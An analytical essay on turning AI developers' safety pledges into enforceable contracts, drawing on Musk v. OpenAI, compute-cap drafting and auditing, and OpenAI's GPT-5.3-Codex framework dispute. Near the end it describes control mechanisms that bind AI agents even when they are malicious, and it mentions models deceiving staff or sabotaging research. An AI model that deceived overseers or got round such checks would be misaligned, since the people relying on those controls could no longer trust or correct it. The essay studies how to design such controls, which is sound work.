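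By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing they would need. That September, Musk emailed the others to tell them to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and refused to give more money until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.)

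Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent until September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, to which it transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary that July, another $2 billion in 2021, and agreed to invest $10 billion more in its successor in January 2023. Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024.

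Elon Musk first asked a court to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company until a trial could be held. In March 2025 the judge refused because Musk had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", as Fortune (2025) reported. She considered it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises.

Musk also argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract, one that the parties state in words. The judge dismissed that claim in May 2025 (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). In her view the emails, though in writing, did not amount to a contract, and she did not base the dismissal on the statute of frauds. She did allow Musk to argue for an implied contract, which a court infers from what people do. That claim never reached trial either, because Musk later had to choose between it and a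 claim for unjust enrichment. He chose unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly kept.

The part of the May 2025 decision most relevant to AI pledges concerned a public statement. OpenAI had announced on its website in December 2015 that it would work "to benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk sued under California's false advertising law, which requires a claimant to have lost money or property because of the statement. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because there was no evidence that he had relied on the announcement. According to his complaint, he had agreed to fund the project six months earlier, and his exhibits showed that he had helped to write the announcement. Most people who read a developer's pledge had no part in writing it, but they would probably struggle to bring this claim too, since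 they haven't spent any money because of the pledge. Gonzalez Rogers also refused to let a group of former OpenAI employees file a brief, because it would not help her decide the legal questions.

Musk did better with charitable trust law. A charitable trust arises when a person, called the settlor, gives property for a charitable purpose and intends to create a trust. The trust doesn't need consideration to be valid. For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, but the state's supreme court extended the right to others in 1964. In a 2005 case, a California court let a donor sue over a heart surgery professorship it had funded, after UCLA allegedly failed to appoint anyone qualified. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a settlor too. OpenAI objected that he had given the money through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised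 funds, which legally own what donors put into them. She rejected the argument because the funds had passed on the money as he advised, and because accepting it would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes. Such a gift does not create a trust, whereas a gift to a hospital for medical research does. Musk replied that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge left this dispute for trial. She also left his fraud claim for trial, because in California a promise that someone never intends to keep can be fraud, and Brockman's notes might show that he did not intend to keep the promise. But *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that Musk dropped the fraud claims days before jury selection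 began.

The trial lasted three weeks. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* reports that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He testified that he did not understand what OpenAI was doing until 2022, when it was preparing to take $10 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to its 2019 subsidiary and to a 2020 post in which Musk said that Microsoft's exclusive licence to a language model seemed "the opposite of open".

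The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had made or broken a promise. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). His lawyers were still preparing the appeal on 26 May, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. It may be difficult to win. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge regarded the timing as a question of fact and saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of that kind.

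The case's remaining claims include antitrust and federal false advertising, and Musk's AI company, xAI, is a co-plaintiff. The courts may therefore still decide how far a rival can use a developer's public statements against it. By July 2026 the judge had appointed a mediator to help settle these claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

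### What a signed contract would have changed

If OpenAI had signed a one-page agreement with Musk in 2016, promising to remain a nonprofit and publish its technology in return for $5 million a quarter, his payments would have been the consideration. The express-contract claim would almost certainly have survived in May 2025, and Musk wouldn't have needed trust law to show that he could sue.

The agreement would also have made the terms easier to prove. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract". The judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Private assurances to donors and investors can therefore still raise the problem of proof that Parliament faced in 1677, though public pledges mostly avoid it.

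Later investors would also have noticed a signed agreement. In its 2019, 2021 and 2023 contracts with Microsoft, OpenAI represented that the deals would not breach its obligations to anyone else. If Musk had held a signed contract, OpenAI would have had to disclose it, renegotiate it or risk making a false statement to its largest backer. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about OpenAI's commercial plans. Microsoft's lawyers could have checked a signed contract to see what OpenAI had promised those donors.

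The agreement would also have given Musk more time to sue. California allows four years for a claim on a written contract and two for a claim on an unwritten one. The period normally runs from the breach, although courts sometimes start it when the claimant discovers the breach or should have discovered it. Four years before 5 August 2024 is 5 August 2020. The table shows which events would have been recent enough under each limit, assuming that the event broke OpenAI's promise and that Musk knew of it at once.

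| Possible breach | Time before Musk sued | Two years (unwritten contract, unjust enrichment) | Three years (charitable trust) | Four years (written contract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit subsidiary, March 2019 | About 5 years 5 months | Late | Late | Late |
| Microsoft's $1 billion, July 2019 | Just over 5 years | Late | Late | Late |
| Exclusive licence to GPT-3, September 2020 | Just under 4 years | Late | Late | In time |
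| Microsoft's $2 billion, March 2021 | About 3 years 5 months | Late | Late | In time |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, January 2023 | About 1 year 7 months | In time | In time | In time |

Four years might not have been enough time for Musk to sue. If OpenAI broke its promise by creating the subsidiary, the deadline passed in March 2023, and even his earlier suit, filed in state court in February 2024, was almost a year late. If the breach was the exclusive licence, his later suit would have met the deadline with only weeks to spare. The verdict doesn't settle which date is right, because on the trust claim the jury had to decide only whether Musk knew or should have known enough before August 2021. A written contract would have helped him if the breach came in the year before that date.

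The exact terms would therefore have mattered as much as the extra time. An exclusive licence seems to breach a promise to publish the technology, but it less clearly breaches a promise to remain a nonprofit, since the nonprofit still existed. A good contract would have listed the events that counted as a breach and required OpenAI to tell Musk when one occurred. Similarly, Developer X could promise to notify its investor within ten days if a training run passed 10^27 FLOP. The two sides would then have little room to argue about when the investor found out.

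The contract would also have needed to cover companies that OpenAI created later. By the end of 2019, most of OpenAI's staff and technology were outside the nonprofit, so a promise from the nonprofit alone would not have covered them. A compute cap has the same weakness if X can train the model through a subsidiary that never signed.

### What a court could order

Even a claimant with a perfect contract may get little from a court. Damages for breach of contract normally aim to put her where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a builder leaves a roof unfinished, the owner can recover the cost of finishing it. But if X trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, its investor may have no measurable loss. The larger model may even have made her shares more valuable. She could recover money she spent because of the promise, or perhaps get her investment back. But a court that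 finds a breach without loss may award only a token sum.

Courts occasionally take away the profits of a breach instead. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, signed an undertaking in 1944 not to reveal official information and later published a memoir without permission. Although the government could prove no financial loss, in 2000 the House of Lords awarded it an amount equal to the royalties his publisher still owed him. The case resembles a broken compute cap in some ways, since Blake profited from doing what he had promised in writing not to do. But the judges reserved this remedy for exceptional cases and stressed the special importance of secrecy in the intelligence services, so a commercial investor couldn't count on getting it. Musk sought up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains", according to The Decoder, but his claim relied on unjust enrichment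 rather than contract.

An order to obey the cap would be more useful. American and English courts usually order someone to perform a contract only if damages would be inadequate and the terms are clear enough to enforce. A compute cap should meet both conditions, because the loss is hard to value and the court can state exactly what X must not do. Courts are also more willing to forbid an act than to supervise a complicated project, so they would probably find it easier to order X not to train a model above 10^27 FLOP than to order it to develop adequate safeguards.

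Timing is the main obstacle. Musk asked for a preliminary order in November 2024, and the judge refused it in March 2025. She offered a trial as early as that autumn, but it did not begin until April 2026. By then, OpenAI had completed an October 2025 restructuring that created a new for-profit company. X could finish a large training run in much less time than Musk waited for a trial. Once the model exists, the investor would have to ask the court to stop X from using or selling it, and a judge might hesitate to do so if the contract mentioned only training.

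The investor therefore needs to know about a training run early enough to ask for an order before it passes the cap. The contract could require X to give 60 days' notice of any run likely to exceed, say, half the cap. X could also agree in the contract that damages would be inadequate. Courts don't have to accept such a statement, but they often give it some weight.

### Agreed sums, escrow and bonds

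The parties can also agree in advance on liquidated damages, a sum the contract fixes for a particular breach, so that the claimant doesn't have to prove how much she lost. Liquidated damages suit promises whose breach causes harm that is hard to measure. However, courts refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

Under the usual American test, which the Restatement adopts, a sum agreed in advance as damages must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. California's statute is more favorable to the claimant in a business contract, since the other side must show that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. English law has been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had stayed almost an hour too long in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate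 interest in keeping spaces available, and the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. An investor or charity could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing dangerous training runs, so English law might suit a compute cap better than the law of most American states.

An example shows how large the sum might need to be. Suppose an investor, Y, puts $200 million into Developer X in return for the compute cap. X breaks the cap and expects to earn an extra $300 million from the larger model. Y can prove only $2 million in losses, mostly the cost of technical advisers. If a court awards her that amount, X still expects to come out $298 million ahead.

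To remove X's financial reason to break the cap, the agreed sum would have to satisfy

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

where *S* is the sum, *G* is what X gains by breaking the promise, and *p* is the probability that Y discovers the breach, proves it and collects the money. With a gain of $300 million and a probability of one half, the sum must be at least $600 million. That is three times Y's investment and 300 times her provable loss, so an American court might well call it a penalty. A sum of $20 million would be much easier to defend, but X would hardly notice it.

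Y could instead hold back part of her investment. She might pay $100 million now and agree to pay the other $100 million on 1 January 2029 only if an independent auditor certifies that X kept to the cap. If X broke the promise and the auditor found out, X would lose the second payment and might also owe Y the $2 million. Even if it owed both, X would still be $198 million ahead, so the arrangement would not stop a company that expected such a large profit. But Y could keep the second $100 million without suing. A court is also less likely to treat the withheld payment as a penalty, because X never earned it, although some courts look past the wording to see whether a condition is really a punishment.

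Escrow does something similar with X's money. X deposits $100 million with a neutral agent, such as a bank, which pays it to Y if the auditor finds a breach and otherwise returns it to X in 2029. Y can collect even if X has become insolvent. The penalty rule still matters, because a breach would cost X its own money.

With a bond, an insurer or bank promises to pay if X breaks the cap, and X pays a fee for the promise. The insurer would normally have a right to recover the money from X, but it would bear the loss if X couldn't pay, so it would have a reason to inspect X's records. An ordinary investor might lack the expertise to do that. Some insurers would probably refuse because they have no history of broken compute caps to base a price on. In England, such a bond may count as a guarantee, depending on its wording. If it does, the 1677 act still applies, and Y needs a signed document.

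None of these arrangements helps if Y would rather not enforce the cap. She owns part of X, and a larger model may make her richer. X could deal with this by giving a charity that works on AI safety its own right to sue. The charity could ask a court to stop a training run, and its interests would be closer to the public's. The sample pledge might then read:

> Developer X, intending to be legally bound, promises Investor Y that it will not train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP before 1 January 2029. Charity Z is an intended beneficiary of this promise and may enforce it. Y will pay X a further $100 million on that date if an independent auditor certifies that X has kept the promise.

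Before certifying anything, the auditor would need to know which operations count towards the 10^27.

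## Write the compute cap

The sample pledge contains an exact number, but an auditor could not apply it as written. It bars Developer X from training "any model" with more than 10^27 FLOP, but it doesn't define "model" or specify how to measure the total. X could argue that later fine-tuning doesn't count, or that a subsidiary did the training. A developer with good lawyers could probably find a reading that allowed almost any large run.

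### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI has already made a promise about computing power with this weakness. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 it disbanded the team of about 25 people after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

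Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One source added that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The words of the pledge fit several readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips. If the team was to have 20% of them in each of the four years, it would get 20,000 chips a year, or 80,000 chip-years in total. If the promise meant 5% a year, it would get 5,000 chips a year, or 20,000 chip-years in total. OpenAI could also have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth, when the chips would be old.

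The percentage also depends on which total it is measured against. If OpenAI's stock of chips later grew to a million, 20,000 chips would be only 2% of it. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That figure, too, depends on which total the sources meant.

In 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI, if it did not plan to honour the pledge, what percentage it was devoting to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). That description could cover work by other teams, and the original four years do not end until July 2027. Kahn's reporting is good evidence that the team did not get what it expected, but the promise is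 worded too loosely to prove that OpenAI broke it.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by promising the team 20,000 chips of a named type, from a stated date, with a monthly report of their use. Developer X's cap is already an absolute quantity, so the growth of X's business can't change its meaning, but the cap still needs an agreed method of counting.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One starts from the design of the model:

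*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

All the figures for Developer X that follow are illustrative. Suppose X trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.6 × 10^14 tokens:

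6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^14 = 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The model used 4% less compute than the cap allows. X then improves it with further training, which adds 10% to the compute and brings the total to 1.056 × 10^27, over the cap. Whether X has broken its promise depends on whether the later training counts.

The contract should also specify "active" parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the Commission offers the formula only for models that use all of them. If X's model had 10^13 parameters in total but used 10^12 for each token, putting the larger number into the formula would give 9.6 × 10^27, almost ten times the cap.

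The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they run, *H* is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. If X uses 200,000 chips with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 and 40% utilisation, together they perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second. They reach 10^27 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

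At 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform 7.5 × 10^26 operations in those 58 days. An auditor who knew only how many chips X used, and for how long, could not tell whether X had reached the cap or stopped 25% below it. X would have to supply evidence of utilisation and would have an obvious reason to prefer a low figure.

Peak speed can also mislead, because many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so *H* should be the peak speed for the precision X used. The sample pledge covers only floating-point operations. X could escape it by training with integer arithmetic, so the cap should cover both integer and floating-point operations.

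Requiring both counts would be sensible because they rely on different records, and a developer that wanted to hide a large run would have to falsify both sets consistently. If the model's design implies 9.6 × 10^26 operations and the chip logs imply 1.3 × 10^27, X should have to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as crashes that forced X to repeat part of the run.

Neither count will be exact. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, partly because developers may have to make estimates before training ends. That margin is too wide for a contractual cap. If X reported 9.6 × 10^26 with a possible error of 30%, the true total could be as high as 1.25 × 10^27. To be sure of staying under the cap, X would have to report no more than about 7.7 × 10^26. Once a run is over, X has complete logs and should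 be able to count more accurately. With a 5% margin, the limit on the reported figure would be about 9.5 × 10^26, and the model in the example would narrowly exceed it at 9.6 × 10^26, even before the later training is counted.

X's cluster could use up the whole cap in less than one quarter, so quarterly reports would be too slow. A weekly total would show Y, the investor who holds X's promise, that X had passed half the cap on about day 29. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before they start a large training run, because they have to plan and allocate it in advance, so X could hardly object that it can't predict the size of a run.

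### How California and the EU count later training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities". Both laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to limit the size of a model, so some imprecision is acceptable. For a model trained with 9.6 × 10^26 operations, another 10% makes no difference to whether it exceeds either threshold, but it decides whether X has exceeded its cap and broken its contract.

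If X did the later training, the two laws would treat it in much the same way. California's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) or other material modification by the developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under either approach, the total is 1.056 × 10^27.

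SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines differ more if one of X's customers does the extra training. SB 53 mentions only modifications that "the developer applies". Under the guidelines, the customer normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9.6 × 10^26 is 3.2 × 10^26, and the customer has used only 9.6 × 10^25. But if the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the customer's training far exceeds. X's contract should not make a breach depend on what a customer knows, though this fallback may suit a regulator.

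| Question | SB 53 | Commission guidelines | Possible rule for X's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operations count? | Integer and floating-point | Floating-point, at any precision | Both types, at any precision |
| Does the developer's later training count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does another company's later training count? | The definition covers only the developer's own modifications | It makes that company a provider above one third of the original compute | Only if the company acts for X or X uses the result |
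| Does generating training data count? | No mention | Yes, unless the data is public | Yes, even if X publishes the data |
| Does training a reward model count? | No mention | No | Yes, because X controls the cost |
| Do failed experiments count? | No mention | No, if X discards the results | No, but they count towards an annual total |

A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission also excludes safety testing. That is a good rule to copy, because a cap that counted tests would give X a reason to run fewer.

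SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is under its control or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The act uses this definition to add up revenue, but X's contract could use it to add up compute, which would stop X from avoiding the cap through a subsidiary. The definition would not cover a joint venture in which X held a minority stake, so the contract should also count compute used by contractors and anyone else who trains a model for X.

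The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the guidelines as not legally binding, but X and Y could make the counting rules binding between themselves by attaching them to the contract. They should attach the actual text, because they might disagree about which version applied if the contract referred only to "the Commission's guidelines". The Commission expects to revise its guidelines, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, although the Commission published a set in July 2025.

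### Ways round the cap

**Split runs.** X could train two models with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each and then merge their weights. Neither run would break the cap, but the merged model would have used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights in a merged model, and X's contract can do the same by defining a model to include every earlier model whose weights went into it.

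Models that stay separate are harder to deal with. X could train five specialists with 9 × 10^26 FLOP each and write a program that sends each question to the right one. Customers would see a single product trained with 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total, but no model would exceed the cap. A limit on all of X's training in a calendar year would close this gap. The cluster in the example could perform about 6.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so an annual limit of 3 × 10^27 would leave it idle or doing other work about half the time. An annual limit is also easier to audit, since nobody has to decide which model each job belonged to. But it would restrict harmless research too, and X would probably want more money for accepting it.

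**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "parent" model, and the student can acquire much of the parent's ability with less compute. If X used 9 × 10^26 FLOP for the parent and 3 × 10^26 for the student, the total would exceed the cap. The Commission does not require developers to count the parent's training. X's contract could count it, but the total would grow with each generation. If X trained every new model on the outputs of the last and used 3 × 10^26 FLOP each time, the fourth model would exceed the cap even though X had never done a very large run. The annual limit is a simpler way to address distillation.

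No such limit would help if the parent belonged to a rival. X could train a student on the outputs of a rival's model built with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and X probably wouldn't know that figure. Even if the contract forbade X to do this deliberately, it could not keep all of the rival's outputs out of X's training data, because people post them on the internet and the Commission accepts that synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

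Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model has written. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 10^12 active parameters would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to write 10^14 tokens. Suppose X keeps the best tenth of those tokens and trains its 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP model partly on them. X's total is 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is under the cap, if it counts only the compute used to generate the tokens it kept, but 1.16 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the cap, if it counts the compute for all of them.

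The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded data, because the developer had to generate all of it to find the best samples. But it exempts publicly accessible data, so X might remove 2 × 10^26 FLOP from its total by putting the data on a website. The contract should therefore count the compute used to generate any training data, whether or not X publishes it. It should treat reinforcement learning similarly, since a model may make many attempts at a task for each one it learns from.

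**Inference compute.** Inference means running a model after it has been trained. A developer can often get better answers by running a model for longer on each question. X could therefore keep to the training cap and still offer a more capable product by using a hundred times as much compute on each answer.

Adding inference to the total would not work, because X would break the cap through ordinary customer use. The model in the example would use 2 × 10^27 FLOP to serve its customers 10^15 tokens. The contract could limit how much compute X uses on a single task, but customers can divide a large task into smaller ones. Testing the model with a large inference budget is a better safeguard, and belongs in the terms on dangerous capabilities.

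If X's researchers find better algorithms that train equally capable models with half the compute, the cap permits a more capable model than it did when X signed. If they do this twice before the end of 2028, 10^27 FLOP will achieve what would have taken 4 × 10^27 at the start. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, and EU law allows it to adjust the thresholds as technology improves.

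X and Y could write a falling cap, such as 10^27 in 2027 and 5 × 10^26 in 2028, but they would have to guess how quickly algorithms will improve, and they might be wrong. They could instead ask the auditor to revise the cap each year, but the cap would then depend on the auditor's judgment rather than a clear number. No definition of compute can solve this problem, because a cap limits only how much arithmetic X uses. Y needs a separate promise about what the resulting model can do.

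### A clause an auditor could apply

With these gaps in mind, the operative part of the contract might read:

> 1. Before 1 January 2029, no X Party will use more than 10^27 operations to train any model.
> 2. The X Parties together will not use more than 3 × 10^27 operations to train models in any calendar year.
> 3. "X Party" means Developer X, its affiliates, and anyone who trains a model for X or an affiliate.
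> 4. "Model" includes every earlier model whose weights an X Party used to create it. All training counts towards the total, including training before this agreement and after release.
> 5. "Operations" means integer and floating-point operations of any precision. They include operations used for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, reward models, and generating training data, including data an X Party discards or publishes. They exclude safety tests and service to customers.
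> 6. Experiments whose results the X Parties discard count only towards the annual limit.
> 7. X will count operations from the model's design and from hardware records. The higher figure, plus 5%, must not exceed either limit.
> 8. X will send the auditor weekly totals and notify the auditor and Investor Y at least 60 days before starting any run likely to exceed 5 × 10^26 operations.
> 9. X will keep the records in the schedule until 1 January 2034.

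The schedule would list the records the auditor needs, including an inventory of every chip the X Parties own or rent, and a log of each training job showing the type and number of chips, the start and end times, the precision and the utilisation. X would also have to record each model's active parameters and training tokens, the earlier models it came from, and the jobs that generated its data. The 2034 date gives Y five years after the cap ends, which is longer than California's four-year limit for suing on a written contract.

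The clause has a practical advantage over the sample pledge even if nobody sues. X's engineers can build the limits into their planning software, and a manager who wants to exceed one will know that she needs permission. But X could still dispute how the clause applies, for example by describing a large run as an experiment whose results it discarded, even though its staff learned a great deal from it. The annual limit restricts how much compute X could use this way.

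The exception for experiments may also become harder to apply. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". That exclusion applies less clearly if AI agents run the experiments and use the results to design the next training run. X and Y should settle this in the contract. The simplest rule would treat human and AI researchers alike, because the auditor could not easily separate their contributions.

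### How X could prove its count

**Cloud records** are the easiest evidence to get. If X rents its chips, the cloud company already records how many X used and for how long so it can bill X. The contract only needs to require X to let the cloud company send those records to the auditor.

Billing records can sometimes show that X stayed under the cap, without any evidence of utilisation. At full speed, one of the chips in the example performs 9 × 10^18 operations an hour, so X would need at least 111 million chip-hours to reach the cap. If the bills show only 80 million across all its suppliers, X cannot have broken it. The 58-day run used about 278 million chip-hours, so the bills alone could not rule out a breach. The auditor would also need to see what the chips were doing, because the bills don't show whether they were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

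It is harder to prove that X has no other chips. X may use several cloud companies or own data centres, and even a complete set of bills from one supplier would not cover the others. Purchase records and electricity bills would help. A cluster of 200,000 modern AI chips draws hundreds of megawatts, which is difficult to hide from an auditor with access to X's accounts. A cloud company may also be one of X's investors and want the larger model, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the cloud company's records alone.

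Audits can fill many of these gaps with existing methods. An auditor can compare job logs with bills, interview engineers and check who is able to alter the records. She might also ask X to repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, to see whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy (small differences between runs are normal). A match would be good evidence that the declared training produced the model, though the test would be expensive for a large model.

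X would have to prepare some of the material anyway if it sold the model in the EU. The AI Act requires technical documentation that covers the computing resources used in training. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission. The guidelines ask for an estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of the method. X could give the auditor the same documents. In 2026, an audit supported by cloud records is the most realistic option for a contract like this, although few auditors can have much experience of certifying a training run.

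**Hardware-enabled commitments** would build the check into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. The second processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement that X had trained a model with less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. An enclosure would erase the secret key needed to sign such statements if somebody tried to open it.

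The processors could also enforce a limit by stopping when they reach it. That would avoid the delay of a lawsuit, but it would work only if X couldn't change the rule alone. Petrie and colleagues envisage that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. For this contract, the processors should accept a change only if both X and Y have signed it.

The proposal was at an early stage in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but several technical problems remained, and they expected early versions to compromise on security. Some of the technology already existed in chips that encrypt data while processing it, but this protection did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, as any large training run is. Petrie and colleagues wanted a design that could resist tampering by a hostile state. An investor could accept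 something weaker, but X and Y would be unwise to rely on such chips for a cap that ends in 2029. Even a perfect version would cover only the chips that had it, so the auditor would still have to look for chips without it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a newer approach, **machine-checked contracts**, for controlling AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by using other software. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. Before the agent takes any action the agreement covers, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will not break the terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

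In their main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family with a budget of €2,000. The agent can choose hotels in any order, but before each booking it must prove that the total, including fees, will stay within the budget. A compute cap could work similarly. If X's AI agents launched its training jobs, an agent would have to prove, before starting a job of 10^26 operations, that the model's total would stay below 10^27. The check would apply whether the agent was careless or trying to get round the limit.

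Ciliberto and colleagues have proved that, under stated assumptions, the agreed limits hold even if the agent is malicious, and they have published code and computer-checked proofs. But their October 2026 paper is version 0.1, and it develops the system for one agent under one contract. The Airlock controls an agent's requests to use software, not the arithmetic inside a training run. For X's cap, it would need an accurate count of the operations each job used, which would have to come from the same hardware records that the auditor checks. X would also have to route every job through the Airlock, because it could not stop an engineer from starting one by hand on another cluster.

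## Write the safety threshold and what follows from it

Investor Y also needs a promise about what Developer X's models can do. A first draft of this safety threshold might read:

> Developer X will not deploy a model with dangerous cyber capabilities until it has adequate safeguards.

X and Y could disagree about nearly every word of this. Before anyone can apply it, the contract has to settle:

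- which capability triggers the duty
- how X will test for it
- who decides whether the model has it
- what X must then do
- when X must do it
- what happens if the test is inconclusive

Drafters easily forget about inconclusive tests, which were at the centre of a dispute over one of OpenAI's models in February 2026.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), made a weaker claim. It states that there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but that OpenAI treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

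The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". For such a model, the framework requires:

- security controls to protect the model from theft
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
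- safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment"

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. It could do harm inside OpenAI even if no customer used it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said this model had not shown that ability. The complaint had legal weight because SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that the state attorney general's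 office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

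### Which reading fits the text

In the framework's table of thresholds, the row for High cyber capability lists the requirement for misalignment safeguards in the safeguards column, which doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the next column, in a description of the harm such a model could do. OpenAI could argue that this description explains what the safeguards are for, so a model that can't do that harm doesn't need them. That reading is possible, but it isn't the natural one.

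An appendix makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is to show, with tests of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that the requirement applies to every High model, because the option would have little purpose if models without autonomy were already exempt. The best support for OpenAI's reading is a separate table, which lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

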